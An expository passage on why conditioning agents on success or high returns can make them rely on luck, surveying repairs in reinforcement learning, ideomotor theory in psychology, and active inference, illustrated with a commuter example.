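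Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) present the company's later model as a steerable generalist in *π0.7*. Other researchers have also used the labels. *ExToken* (2026), a paper on robot exploration, describes the method in its preliminaries and credits it with learning from failed attempts without a policy gradient. *CFG-Policy* (2026) keeps the guidance but drops the restriction to fixed recordings. It combines a policy that explores with another that exploits what is known, and trains one of them through interaction.

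### What the model has to store

A value-based agent contains an estimate of the return it can expect. The decision transformer's training loss doesn't require such an estimate, because it only compares predicted actions with recorded ones. Chen and colleagues found no benefit from also having the model predict states or returns. Decision Diffuser does generate a possible future before the agent acts, while the decision transformer outputs one action at a time.

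A network might still compute a value internally because doing so helps it predict actions. Chen and colleagues trained a version of their model to predict the return in Key-to-Door. Its estimate of success changed during the episode, and its attention (the weight it put on each earlier step) concentrated on moments such as picking up the key. This shows that a transformer can learn values when trained to, but leaves open whether the ordinary model learns them without that training.

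The model's outputs don't show whether it represents the chance of success, either. In the commuter's diary, she cycled on 75% of the mornings when she caught the train and on 12.5% of those when she missed it. A second commuter could have the same two percentages if she cycled two mornings in three and caught the train 97.5% of the time by bicycle and 65% of the time by bus. But she would catch the train on 87% of mornings, compared with 60% for the first commuter. A model could therefore give the correct probability of cycling for both women, given the outcome, without representing how likely either woman is to catch the train.

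If the label is sometimes hidden during training, the model also learns to predict how often each woman cycles overall, and this third prediction differs between the two women. For the first commuter, an overall rate of 50% is possible only if she succeeds on 60% of mornings. So anyone with all three predictions could calculate her chance of success, even if no part of the network represents it.

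The same calculation on the Physical Intelligence policy would give the share of the usual actions in a situation that count as good, because the policy's labels mark good actions rather than completed tasks. It would not show whether the shirt will end up folded. A separate value network estimates that. The developers use this network to label recordings, and the robot doesn't need it while it works.

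## Why does conditioning on success make an agent count on luck?

Suppose the trains aren't running, and the commuter can either wait for a replacement bus or drive along a back road. The bus makes her fifteen minutes late. The road is clear one morning in ten, which gets her there on time, but on the other nine it is jammed and she arrives fifty minutes late. At −1 for every five minutes of delay, the bus yields −3. The road yields 0 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise, for a mean of −9, so she should take the bus.

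Exact conditioning on the optimality variable favours the road. With a uniform prior over the two actions, the calculation has only three cases.

| Morning | Prior probability | exp(reward) | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 0.50 | 0.0498 | 0.332 |
| Road, clear | 0.05 | 1 | 0.667 |
| Road, jammed | 0.45 | 0.00005 | 0.0003 |

Conditioning on success raises the probability that she takes the road from 0.5 to 0.67. It also raises the probability that the road is clear when she takes it, from 0.1 to 0.9996. Conditioning updates both probabilities in the same way, even though she can choose whether to drive but can't influence the traffic.

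She may still correctly believe that she will probably be late if she drives. But the 0.67 probability of driving already includes the luck, so keeping her beliefs accurate afterwards doesn't improve her choice. The size of the possible loss hardly matters either. If the reward for hitting a jam were −1,000 instead of −10, the posterior probability of driving would still be 0.67, although the mean reward for driving would be −900.

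A return-conditioned model does worse. Asked for a return of 0, it always takes the road, because no bus journey ever had that return.

### Success at what?

However, *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* proves that a policy conditioned exactly on success never has a lower success rate than the policy it started from. The relative gain is at least the "action-influence", which is the variance of the success rates across the agent's usual actions, divided by the square of their mean. For a single decision, the gain equals the action-influence. The commuter's success rates of 0.9 and 0.3 have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so the action-influence is 0.25, and conditioning raised her rate by a quarter, from 0.60 to 0.75. When the actions have similar success rates, conditioning barely changes the policy.

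The theorem also holds in the gamble, but "success" there means that the optimality variable equals 1. The probability of success rises from 0.075 under random choice to 0.083 under the conditioned policy, while the mean reward falls from −6 to −7. Exponentiating the reward gives an on-time arrival about twenty times the weight of a bus journey, and gives a bad delay almost the same weight as a disastrous one. So the agent counts on luck because the event it conditions on is a poor proxy for what its designer wants.

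The paper describes a labelling that avoids this. It rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1 and counts each episode as a success with probability equal to its rescaled return, much as Toussaint and Storkey did. The bus then succeeds with probability 0.7 and the road with probability 0.1, so after conditioning on success, the commuter takes the bus with probability 0.875.

A common alternative is to count an episode as a success if its return exceeds some threshold. The paper illustrates the threshold's effect with 100 actions. One reliably returns about 0.9, and the other 99 average 0.5 but often return close to 0 or 1. With a moderately high threshold, conditioning on success favours the reliable action and improves the policy more than the faithful labelling does. If the threshold is too high, mostly the volatile actions exceed it, and conditioning makes the policy worse than it was.

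### Holding the odds fixed

Levine traces the fault to the way values pass backwards through a random environment. Under exact conditioning, the soft value of an action is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp(V(s′))]

where the average E runs over the possible next states s′. The best outcome dominates the average because it comes after the exponential. For the back road, this gives log(0.1 + 0.9 × exp(−10)) = −2.30, which is better than the bus's −3.

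In his interpretation, the posterior describes an agent that can alter the odds, with a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the altered odds and the true ones. Making the road certain to be clear would carry a penalty of log(1/0.1) = 2.30. The commuter can't do this, but an agent that could would sensibly accept the 2.30 penalty for a perfect journey instead of losing 3 on the bus.

His repair uses variational inference. The search for an approximate posterior considers only distributions that keep the true starting state and the true transition probabilities, and vary only in the policy π:

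q(τ) = p(s_1) × Π_t p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) π(a_t | s_t)

The transition probabilities appear both in q and in the exact posterior, so they cancel in the KL divergence between the two. Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising expected reward plus entropy, as in a deterministic environment, but averaged over the true odds. One can again solve this backwards from the last step. The policy affects the next state only through its action, so each action is worth its reward plus the ordinary average of V:

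Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

The *soft Bellman backup* differs from the optimistic version only in averaging the values themselves instead of their exponentials. V is still the log-sum-exp of the Q-values, and the policy is still proportional to exp(Q). The road is worth −9, so the probability of taking the bus is 1 / (1 + exp(−6)), or about 0.998.

| How the commuter chooses | Probability of taking the road | Mean reward |
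|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.50 | −6.00 |
| Asking for a return of 0 | 1 | −9.00 |
| Exact conditioning on optimality | 0.67 | −7.01 |
| Conditioning on rescaled reward | 0.125 | −3.75 |
| Conditioning with the odds held fixed | 0.002 | −3.01 |

Statisticians usually restrict a variational family because the exact posterior is too hard to compute. Here the exact posterior takes only three rows of a table to compute, and the restricted answer approximates it poorly, with a KL divergence of 1.10. The commuter chooses better because the restricted answer differs from the exact posterior. The laws of probability don't require holding the traffic fixed while her action varies. The modeler has to add that constraint, and Levine concedes that this departure from the standard framework is a little unsatisfying.

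### Planning as its own kind of inference

Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku put the restriction into the definition of the problem. They score a policy by

(1/λ) log E[exp(λR)]

where R is the total reward and λ is a positive number that sets the appetite for risk. In their variational form, the price of altering the odds is the KL divergence divided by λ. With λ = 1, the commuter can imagine a clear road for 2.30, so even this kind of planner takes the gamble. Once λ is below about 0.77, the price exceeds 3 and the planner takes the bus. As λ approaches zero, the price grows without limit, and only the true odds remain. That limit is ordinary planning for the highest expected reward, and adding an entropy bonus to it gives exactly Levine's repaired objective.

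They also separate planning from three standard kinds of inference by how each treats actions and chance events. *Marginal* inference sums over both. *Maximum a posteriori* (MAP) inference looks for the single most probable combination of actions and events. *Marginal MAP* looks for the best fixed sequence of actions, summing over events. Planning also sums over events, but it looks for the best policy, which can react to what happens.

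Suppose a train is equally likely to leave from platform 1 or platform 2, and a board at the station entrance shows which. The weather is equally likely to be wet or dry and doesn't affect whether the commuter catches the train. The four kinds of inference give different estimates of the commuter's best chance of catching it.

| Kind of inference | Estimate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MAP | 0.25 | Counts one platform and one kind of weather |
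| Marginal, with a uniform prior over actions | 0.5 | Averages over right and wrong platforms |
| Marginal MAP | 0.5 | Commits to a platform in advance |
| Planning | 1 | Follows the board |

Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku prove that this ranking holds in general. Planning's value is always at least as high as marginal MAP's, which is always at least as high as either of the other two. Marginal inference without a prior over actions overestimates instead. When nothing is random, planning, MAP and marginal MAP agree, which explains why researchers could use them interchangeably for so long.

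A low estimate can lead to a bad decision even if the agent would have reacted correctly later. If a coach got the commuter to work with probability 0.6, a marginal MAP planner would choose the coach over the station.

Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku built a test for this error, in which an agent could give up some reward so that it would need to react less to its environment. Their own method, which approximates planning inference, didn't do this and earned a reward of 1. A strong planner based on marginal MAP did, and earned 0.33.

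They also generated 5,000 random problems small enough to solve exactly. When randomness was high, their approximate method chose better actions than exact versions of the other kinds of inference. When randomness was low, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better, because the approximation error then mattered more than the choice of inference. On six sets of tasks from a 2011 planning competition, their method was competitive on the four sets with little randomness. On the other two, it clearly beat the marginal MAP planner, whose predecessor had come second in the 2018 competition. None of these tasks was as random as the problems where planning inference had its largest advantage.

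### When a request for a high return works

A return-conditioned model contains no explicit transition probabilities that a designer could hold fixed. It learns which actions went with a return, including returns that came from luck. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out when this is harmless. They assume unlimited data, rewards between 0 and 1, and episodes of H steps, and they impose three conditions:

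- The requested return occurs in the recordings with probability at least α from every starting state.
- At each step, the environment departs from a fixed, deterministic response with probability at most ε.
- The request falls by each reward received, as it does in the decision transformer.

The mean return then falls short of the request by at most

ε (1/α + 2) H²

If the environment is fully deterministic, ε is zero and the model achieves what the user requests. A user who requests the best achievable return then gets an optimal policy, provided that return occurs in the data. For the gamble, ε is 0.1 and α is 0.05, so the bound on rescaled rewards is 2.2. Those rewards span only 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this case.

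Requesting a return of −3 would avoid the gamble, because only the bus gives that return. But the user would have to know the best dependable return in advance, and in some problems no request works. Suppose a good action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the recordings, while a bad action succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%. Each accounts for half of the recorded successes, so a model asked for success chooses between them evenly and succeeds 50% of the time instead of 90%.

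The first condition causes trouble even without randomness. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a deterministic problem with four states in which only very high returns are evidence for the right first move. With 20 steps, fewer than one recording in ten billion has a return that high. A value-based method needs only data that include each transition.

They found the same weakness in neural networks trained on recordings of random walks to steer a point to a goal. When the goal gave a reward of 1 and a ring around it gave −1, almost no recording had a positive total, and the return-conditioned models never achieved one. When the reward instead rose gradually towards the goal, the models did well, though not as well as implicit Q-learning. On standard datasets, value-based methods won most of the comparisons, by a wide margin in mazes that required stitching. The decision transformer did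 best on a task with a pen, which had only 25 human demonstrations.

None of those datasets has random transitions, so these failures come from problems with coverage and stitching, and the experiments don't test luck. The walking robots and Atari games in the original decision transformer results are also deterministic or nearly so, so good scores on them are weak evidence of how such a model would handle the back road.

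### Asking only for what the agent controls

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested the decision transformer on three tasks they built with random outcomes. In the simplest, one action always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. A model conditioned on a reward of 1 takes the second action a third of the time, so its mean reward is −0.17, no matter how much training data it has.

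They prove that a model trained this way can reliably achieve a goal only if conditioning on the goal leaves the environment's transition probabilities unchanged. The labels "she took the bus" and "she took the road" meet this requirement. "She arrived on time" fails it, because the roads are unusually clear on mornings when she does. The theorem applies the requirement to the choice of label, whereas Levine's fix applies it to the inference.

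Their method, ESPER, learns suitable labels in three steps:

1. One network sorts the recordings into groups. A second network tries to predict the next state from the group and the history, and the first is trained to make the group useless for this. It must also make the group informative about the agent's actions, which stops it from putting every recording in one group.
2. ESPER computes the average return of each group.
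3. A decision transformer trains on these averages in place of the actual returns.

Every drive along the back road would then be labelled −9, whether or not the road was clear, so a request for −3 or better would lead the agent to take the bus.

The table gives the best average return of each method over three training runs. The maximum is 1 on every task.

| Task | Decision transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
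|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In Connect Four, the opponent neglects the rightmost column 20% of the time, and some of the recordings come from a player who uses only that column. The decision transformer's score on this task is uncertain because the paper gives 0.8 in its results table but an average never above 0.2 in its text. In 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle, increasing the data from 5% to 100% of five million steps brought ESPER's results closer to the requested returns but didn't help the decision transformer.

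These results are strong, but they come from only three tasks, all designed to expose the fault. ESPER also depends on a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and Paster and colleagues warn that its adversarial training can be sensitive to settings. A designer who can already estimate values well can more simply use advantage labels like those in ACT.

### Choosing an action is not observing one

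All of these repairs assume that the recordings show the true odds for each action, but they may not. Suppose the commuter used to listen to the traffic report and drove only when it reported a clear road. In her diary, the road is clear every time she drives. A model trained on the diary without the traffic reports would learn that driving always gets her there on time. Holding the odds fixed doesn't help, because the model learned the wrong odds.

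*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses this error using an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that watches the expert but doesn't know the location correctly predicts a prize whenever the expert opens a box. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks box 1 at random, treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, just as it did the expert's, and becomes certain that box 1 holds the prize. The paper calls this a *self-delusion*.

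The remedy is to treat the model's own action as an *intervention*, which Judea Pearl's notation writes as do(a). Conditioning on an action uses it as evidence about whatever normally causes that action. Intervening cuts the link to those causes and keeps only the effects. If θ is the location of the prize,

P(prize | a) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ | a) = 1

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = 0.5

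The two formulas differ only in whether the action changes the probability of θ. They agree if the model observes everything that influenced both the expert's choice and the outcome, and nearly agree if its observations reveal most of it.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated an imitator on a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert it imitated chose the best arm 60% of the time. In three runs of 20 rounds each, an imitator that conditioned on its own past choices tended to repeat them, and it settled on a wrong arm in two of the runs. An imitator that treated its past choices as interventions was mostly choosing the best arm by the end of all three runs. Three runs can only illustrate the theory, but they show how a sequence model's own outputs can lead it into a mistake.

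Learning to intervene takes more than a large set of recordings. Ortega and colleagues propose a training scheme in which the model acts, and an expert who knows the hidden facts then reveals what they would have done. With recordings alone, there is no expert to ask, and the researchers describe the general problem as open.

They extend the argument to goals. Requesting a goal is also something that an agent or its user does, so it can't be evidence about hidden facts that are already settled. Suppose the traffic on the back road is fixed before the commuter gets up. Exact conditioning on optimality raises her probability that the road is clear from 0.1 to 0.70, even though she has learned nothing new about the traffic. Her wish to be on time can't justify that change the way a traffic report could.

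An agent that acts well in an uncertain world therefore has to keep what it hopes for separate from what it expects. This constrains any theory that stores goals as predictions, including active inference. An agent can meet the constraint without having two separate parts. ESPER separates luck from skill while preparing the labels, and the finished policy just receives a number and predicts an action. The constraint also disappears when the environment is deterministic, which is the case for a language model writing a text on its own, until a person replies.

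## Do people represent goals as expected perceptions?

*Ideomotor theory* is an old account of voluntary movement. It holds that a person selects a movement by anticipating its perceptible effects. *Action effect anticipation* (Waszak, Cardoso-Leite and Hughes, 2012) gives the example of a light switch, where the idea of turning on the light activates the movement that presses the switch. If human action involved nothing more, people would work much like a predictor conditioned on success. They would represent a goal as something they expect to perceive, then fill in the action that usually leads to it.

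### From effects back to movements

People can move without knowing much about how they do it. Bach, Frank and Kunde (2022), in *Why motor imagery is not really motoric*, point out that most people can't say where the muscles that move their fingers are (many are in the arms) or how they steer a bicycle (by leaning). William James wrote in 1890 that "we are only conversant with the outward results of our volition". Ideomotor theorists argue that people control their muscles by bringing those results to mind.

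The German philosopher Hermann Lotze had already proposed a two-stage account of how this might happen, which Hommel (2003) describes in *Planning and Representing Intentional Action*. In the first stage, a baby, or an adult new to a task, moves more or less at random and perceives what follows. Each movement becomes associated with its effects, and the association runs in both directions. In the second stage, the person imagines an effect, and this activates the movement that previously produced it. James concluded that nobody can make a movement voluntarily the first time, because they must first find out by accident what it does.

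Babies seem to learn this way. Two-month-olds can learn to move a mobile above their crib by moving their legs, and Hommel reports that once they have learned this, seeing the mobile move makes their legs move again.

Hindsight relabelling, which made use of the commuter's accidental trip to the library, works in much the same way. Both kinds of learner need only a record of which movements went with which results, not a reward.

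Johann Friedrich Herbart published a version of the idea in 1825, but the name came from the British physiologist William Carpenter, who in 1852 used "ideomotor action" for unintended movements, such as those that slide the pointer across a Ouija board. James made it a principle of all voluntary behaviour. Psychologists largely dropped the idea in the first half of the twentieth century, and Anthony Greenwald revived it in 1970. Wolfgang Prinz later proposed that the mind uses a common code for perceiving events and planning actions.

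In 2001 Bernhard Hommel, Prinz and two colleagues developed this proposal into the *theory of event coding*. Its central idea is the *event file*, a bundle of features belonging to one event, as Janczyk, Giesen and colleagues explain in *Perception and action as viewed from the Theory of Event Coding* (2022). The features describe things in the world, such as a tone's high pitch or a lamp's position on the left, rather than activity in the ear or eye. Perception and planning use the same features. Activating one feature spreads activation to the rest of its file, and when enough features of an action are active, the movement follows.

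The theory also predicts that while an action plan is using a feature, other processes have less access to it. *Investigating ideomotor cognition with motorvisual priming paradigms* (Thomaschke, 2012) reviews experiments that found this effect. For example, people who were pressing a left or right key had more trouble recognising an arrow that pointed the same way. This interference suggests that planning a keypress and seeing an arrow have something in common.

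Some versions of the theory hold that people can intentionally select or start an action only by anticipating its sensory effects. Kunde, Koch and Hoffmann (2004) describe the principle as radical for this reason.

### Can an effect influence an action before it happens?

The best-known test of the learned association is an experiment that Birgit Elsner and Hommel published in 2001. Participants pressed a left or a right key about 200 times, choosing freely each time. One key always produced a high tone and the other a low one, and the experimenters told the participants that the tones didn't matter. In the second part, one group had to answer each tone with the key that had produced it, and the other group had to answer with the other key. The first group responded faster. In further experiments, people could answer a tone with either key, and *Ideomotor Action* reports that they more often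 chose the one that had produced it. Elsner and Hommel later found that people learned such associations only if the effect came within about a second of the action.

This shows that an effect can call up a movement, but in these experiments people heard the tone before they moved, whereas in ordinary action the effect comes afterwards. Wilfried Kunde addressed this in 2001 by having participants press one of four keys in a row in response to a colour. Each keypress made a mark appear in one of four positions on a screen. Participants responded faster when the mark's position matched the key's. The mark appeared only after the keypress, so it could affect the response time only if people anticipated it.

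Kunde and his colleagues found similar effects with force and duration. People started a forceful keypress sooner when a loud sound would follow it, and a soft one sooner when a quiet sound would follow. In Kunde (2003), people took longer to start a response when its effect would last longer. Whether a keypress and its effect matched in duration still mattered when people knew in advance which response to make, so at least part of the influence comes after the choice.

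Pfister, Melcher and colleagues (2014), in *Neural Correlates of Ideomotor Effect Anticipations*, looked for this process in the brain. They scanned 18 people who pressed a left or right key to make a blue square appear. A cue at the start of each trial showed whether the square would appear on the same side as the key, on the opposite side or in the middle. On a third of the trials people chose the key themselves, and on the rest an arrow showed them which to press. When they chose freely, they were 19 milliseconds slower if the square would appear on the opposite side rather than the same side. When they followed the arrow, the difference was 4 milliseconds.

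People with a larger difference on free choices also showed a larger increase in activity in five brain regions when they chose freely. One was in the inferior parietal cortex, which other studies link to the intention to move. Another was in the parahippocampal gyrus, which Pfister and colleagues think was retrieving knowledge about where the squares would appear. These locations are tentative because the sample was small and the analysis didn't correct for the many brain locations it tested.

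Small samples are a problem throughout this research. Kunde's first experiment had ten participants. Janczyk and colleagues repeated six classic experiments, including Kunde's and one of Elsner and Hommel's, with samples of about 120 people in four German laboratories. They replicated the main results, but the effects were considerably smaller than originally reported.

The evidence for learning has since weakened. In *An attempt to replicate action-effect learning and its generalization without stimulus-stimulus learning*, Ahrens, Liesefeld and colleagues (2026) had people freely press two keys, one of which produced a picture of a banana and the other a pig. Later, one of these pictures appeared just before a box showed them which key to press. People were no faster when the picture matched the key. A second experiment, which kept showing the effects during the test, found no advantage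 either.

A third experiment did find an effect. It closely followed an earlier study in which a highlighted box showed people which key to press during the learning phase as well. The box also determined which picture came next, so people could have learned to associate the picture with the box rather than with their own action. None of the three experiments showed that learning carried over to similar pictures, such as a pineapple in place of the banana. If that result holds generally, the laboratory effect is a poor model of everyday skill, since people can usually get coffee from a machine they haven't used before.

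Ahrens and colleagues also describe a problem with tests that let people choose a key. In several recent studies, most participants chose more or less at random, while a few nearly always chose the matching key and produced the average effect by themselves. Those few may be following a deliberate strategy. Janczyk and colleagues repeated an Elsner and Hommel experiment of this kind, so getting the same result doesn't show that the tones worked automatically. Kunde's results don't have this problem because they are based on speed and don't depend on an earlier learning phase.

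### Associations or beliefs about causes?

In *Thoughts About Actions and Outcomes* (2023), Ruud Custers argues that people's causal models of their actions could explain many of these findings. He accepts the ideomotor mechanism for effects on the body because, he says, a given motor command always produces the same movement, so repetition can fix the association between them. But pressing a button can type a letter, play a note or ring a doorbell. To produce distant effects like these, a person needs to know what the button does in the present situation. Custers thinks a causal belief explains this better than a fixed association.

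Hommel and Eder (2024) reply in *Modern Ideomotor Theory of Goal-Directed Action is not What You Think* that Custers is attacking an outdated theory. In their version, people can learn what an action does from a single experience, from imitation or from verbal instructions. An event file also stores the context, so the same movement can have different effects in different places. They also reject his contrast between near and distant effects, because the body can combine muscles in many ways to make the same movement.

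They also argue that causal beliefs can't explain why perceiving an effect makes it easier to perform the action that causes it. Someone who believes that the left key causes a high tone has no reason to press it on hearing one. Yet hearing the tone makes pressing the left key easier, even when people are busy with a demanding second task. In other experiments, stimuli too brief to notice consciously also made the matching action easier. Young infants and animals show similar effects, though they have little capacity for reasoning about causes.

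I think the reply rebuts the claim that causal beliefs explain everything, particularly by citing the effects of unnoticed stimuli. It is less fair when it calls the theory of repeated pairing a straw man. Hommel himself wrote in 2003 that repeated co-occurrence creates the associations, and in 2022 Bach and colleagues still wrote that established laws of associative learning can account for them. The newer version's flexibility also makes it harder to test. If people can acquire an event file by repetition, observation or instruction, and it can be rigid or easy to change, few findings about learning could count against the theory.

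The dispute has limited bearing on the question of wanting. The commuter may associate leaning with turning or believe that leaning causes turning, but either way she has only learned how to turn, which gives her no reason to turn towards the station.

### Anticipating without wanting

Ideomotor theorists usually describe the anticipated effect as one that the person desires or intends, but the experiments mostly leave out desire. Waszak and colleagues note that studies of action outcomes in monkeys use rewards and punishments, whereas studies in humans use sensory effects with no value of their own. Participants in Pfister and colleagues' scanner study had no reason to want a blue square on the left. The 19-millisecond difference therefore shows that people anticipate even effects they don't care about.

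A person can vividly anticipate an effect while intending not to produce it, and the anticipation can work against that intention. In a 2018 study by Colton and colleagues, people imagined sequences of finger movements while keeping their fingers still. When a picture of the movement they were imagining suddenly appeared, they sometimes made the movement by mistake. Bach and colleagues suggest that people can normally imagine an action without performing it because they suppress the movement or raise the threshold for releasing it.

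Hommel and Eder cite experiments in which stimuli resembling an action's effects primed that action even though it led to a painful electric shock. They use this result against Custers, since nobody would deliberately apply a causal belief to get a shock. The result also shows that an anticipated effect can favour an action without being attractive.

Studies of food and drug cues separate the two more directly. Psychologists *devalue* a reward, for example by letting people eat their fill of it, much as the closed office devalued the commuter's train. They combine this with *Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*, a procedure first used with animals. Waszak and colleagues describe a version in which an animal learns that food follows a flash of light and sugar follows a sound. It separately learns to press one lever for food and another for sugar. When the light later flashes, the animal becomes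 more likely to press the lever for food, although nobody trained it to press in response to the light.

In 2014, Watson, de Wit, Hommel and Wiers had people press keys for chocolate or popcorn. People who had eaten their fill of one food worked less for it, but a picture that signalled that food still made them press its key more often. Hogarth and Chase had found the same pattern in 2011 with smokers who could work for tobacco or chocolate. Reducing a reward's value made people choose it less overall, but did not change how much its cue increased that choice.

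On an ideomotor reading, the picture calls up the idea of popcorn, which calls up the keypress, and the person's appetite plays no part. People may instead take the picture as a hint that the popcorn key is the one currently earning snacks, and press it because they hardly mind getting a snack they don't want. In that case a belief about the key drives the response, as Custers would expect. On either reading, the cue's influence doesn't depend on how much the person wants the popcorn. Wanting still matters in the same experiments, because people respond less overall for the devalued food, so both influences apparently operate at once.

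Defining wanting an effect as anticipating it strongly enough to act leaves out the attitude that made the person work less for popcorn after eating it. Under that definition, the person who is full of popcorn would want it a little more whenever the picture appears, which is a possible way to talk about a craving.

### Goals that don't look like anything

Many goals also have no particular appearance. The commuter may want to get in touch with a friend, which she can do by phoning or emailing, and these look and sound quite different. In *Hierarchy of idea-guided action and perception-guided movement* (2012), Ondobaka and Bekkering argue that the usual ideomotor principle explains how she picks up the phone but not why she picks it up instead of the laptop.

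In one experiment, two people sat at a touchscreen that showed playing cards. One person chose the higher or the lower of two cards. The other then had to follow the same rule or the opposite one with a new pair. The correct card was sometimes on the side the first person had reached towards and sometimes on the other side. Seeing a similar reach influenced the second person's movement only when both were looking for the same kind of card. In studies with a lever that could turn around either of two points, seeing a partner's movement likewise had an effect only when both people used the same rule to reach the target.

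So a goal such as "choose the higher card" can determine whether a perceived movement has any influence. The higher card can be on either side and have any number of faces, so nobody could represent this goal as a single expected image. Ondobaka and Bekkering propose adding a higher level to the theory, where an expectation about the abstract goal guides expectations about particular movements. They take this idea partly from active inference, which also explains movement as the fulfilment of predictions. The extension allows for abstract goals, but people in the card experiment looked for the higher card because the experimenters had told them to, and an expectation of finding it doesn't explain why they followed the instructions.

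Newer versions of the theory do address how people select effects. Hommel and Eder write that a person acts on the difference between the present state and a desired one, which is why people plan to press the light switch only when the room is dark. But a difference between what someone anticipates and what she perceives doesn't by itself determine which of the two she changes. In a dark room, she could press the switch, or she could stop expecting light and conclude that the bulb has failed. The handshake robot had the same two options, and a separate parameter determined which one it took. In the human case, calling the state "desired" already assumes that she will try to change the room rather than her expectation.

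Hommel's recent theory of goals, GOALIATH, describes a goal as a set of criteria, such as "fast" or "safe", which select among event files. When the commuter is late, the "fast" criterion favours the files for cycling over those for walking. This explains how a goal can select an action without a picture of the final result. Yet Hommel and Eder list motives, social rules and expectations among the influences on which action a person selects, and use ideomotor theory to explain how the selected action becomes a plan that the body can carry out. Ideomotor theory explains well how the thought of being on the 8:15 could set the commuter's legs moving, but another theory is needed to explain why she settled on that effect out of all those she could imagine.

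## Can predictions alone move an agent to act?

Ideomotor theory doesn't explain why a person settles on one effect rather than another. According to active inference, the person already expects that effect and acts to make the expectation come true, so no separate desire is needed. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed active inference within *predictive processing*, a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the *prediction error*, the mismatch between prediction and input. The brain can do this by revising the prediction or by changing the world.

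### Expecting to be warm

Suppose the commuter comes home on a winter evening. She gives a high prior probability to feeling a room temperature of 20°C, but she senses 12°C. In a simple version of the theory, she minimises a quantity called *free energy*:

F = ½ a (m − 20)² + ½ b (o − m)²

Here o is the temperature she senses and m is her estimate of the real one. The weights a and b are *precisions*, which set how much her expectation and her senses count. Perception adjusts m, and the best estimate is the average of 20 and 12, weighted by a and b. It is 12.8 if her senses have nine times the precision of her expectation, and 19.2 if the reverse is true. Some error remains either way, and she can bring F to zero only by changing o, so she turns on the heater and leaves it on until the room reaches 20°C.

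The theory explains her reach for the switch in the same way. As Junker and colleagues describe it, her brain predicts the signals it would receive if her arm were already at the switch, and reflexes move the arm until the real signals match.

### Scoring a plan

To choose between plans, newer models use the *expected free energy* G, which scores the future that each plan would bring. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* defines it as

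G(u) = KL(q(s | u) ‖ p̂(s)) + E[−log q(o | s, θ)] − E[log (q(θ | o, s) / q(θ | s))]

where u is a plan, s stands for the states that follow, o for the observations, and θ for whatever the agent doesn't yet know about how its world works. The first term, *risk*, measures how far the agent's forecast under the plan, q, departs from its preferred distribution, p̂. The second, *ambiguity*, is high when even a known state would produce unpredictable observations. The third, *novelty*, is how much the agent expects to learn about θ. Plans with a lower G are more probable. If the agent favours no plan beforehand and its forecasts follow its model, a plan's probability is proportional to exp(−G).

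If the commuter can read the temperature exactly and knows how reliable her heaters are, ambiguity and novelty are zero, and only risk matters.

| Plan | Chance of a warm room | Risk if p̂(warm) = 0.9 | Risk if p̂(warm) = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 1.76 | 5.89 |
| Old heater | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| New heater | 1 | 0.11 | 0.001 |

With the milder preference, the old heater scores better than the new one, which never fails. Risk is lowest when the forecast matches p̂, and p̂ gives a cold room a probability of 0.1, so the new heater makes the room warm more often than p̂ specifies. Someone who only wanted to be warm would choose the new heater, and so would an agent that scored plans by the average of log p̂, which amounts to maximising expected reward. When the preference is strong enough, the old heater no longer scores better.

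### Active inference beside control as inference

Control as inference adds a goal to an accurate model of the world, whereas active inference builds the goal into the model. Millidge and colleagues argue that an agent using active inference loses a degree of freedom because it no longer keeps an accurate model strictly apart from its goals. They associate control as inference with the view that perception and action are separate modules, and active inference with approaches that treat them as one continuous loop.

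Their formula for expected free energy weakens the contrast. It compares the observations the agent expects under a plan with those it favours, much as the risk term in G compares expected and preferred states. If the commuter expected a warm room whatever she did, she would have no reason to choose the heater. An agent that plans this way therefore needs a realistic forecast for each plan as well as a biased prior.

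In *Active Inference or Control as Inference?*, Imohiosen, Watson and Peters (2020) bring the two frameworks closer still. Suppose the commuter keeps an hourly record of the temperature. Up to eight o'clock it contains real readings, and for every later hour she writes in 20°C as though she had already measured it. She can infer the room's temperature from the earlier entries and how to run the heater from the later ones. The same formula covers both inferences, but the spread around each entry represents noise in the thermometer up to eight o'clock and how little a deviation matters after that.

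On this view, active inference is control as inference for an agent that sees its surroundings imperfectly and has goals about what it will observe. Imohiosen and colleagues consider the optimality variable merely a generalisation that allows for other kinds of cost. Millidge and colleagues found that the frameworks differ over information gain, but the free energy that Imohiosen and colleagues use has no term for it, so the two papers are compatible.

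Nuijten and colleagues asked in 2026 which kind of inference active inference is. An agent that only minimises ordinary free energy in a model that includes its preferences performs marginal inference, which can produce plans that assume lucky outcomes. To plan properly, the agent needs the correction that Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues introduced for planning, and it needs further corrections to value information. Ordinary variational inference also treats actions, states and observations alike, so a designer has to specify which variables the agent controls.

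They tested the corrections on three grid worlds they had adapted to reward gathering information. Frozen Lake has hidden holes, and Wumpus World has hidden pits and a monster. In RockSample, an agent can check from a distance whether rocks are good or bad, sample them, or leave for a reward of 1.

| Method | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, mean reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
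| Ordinary inference | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Planning for expected reward | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
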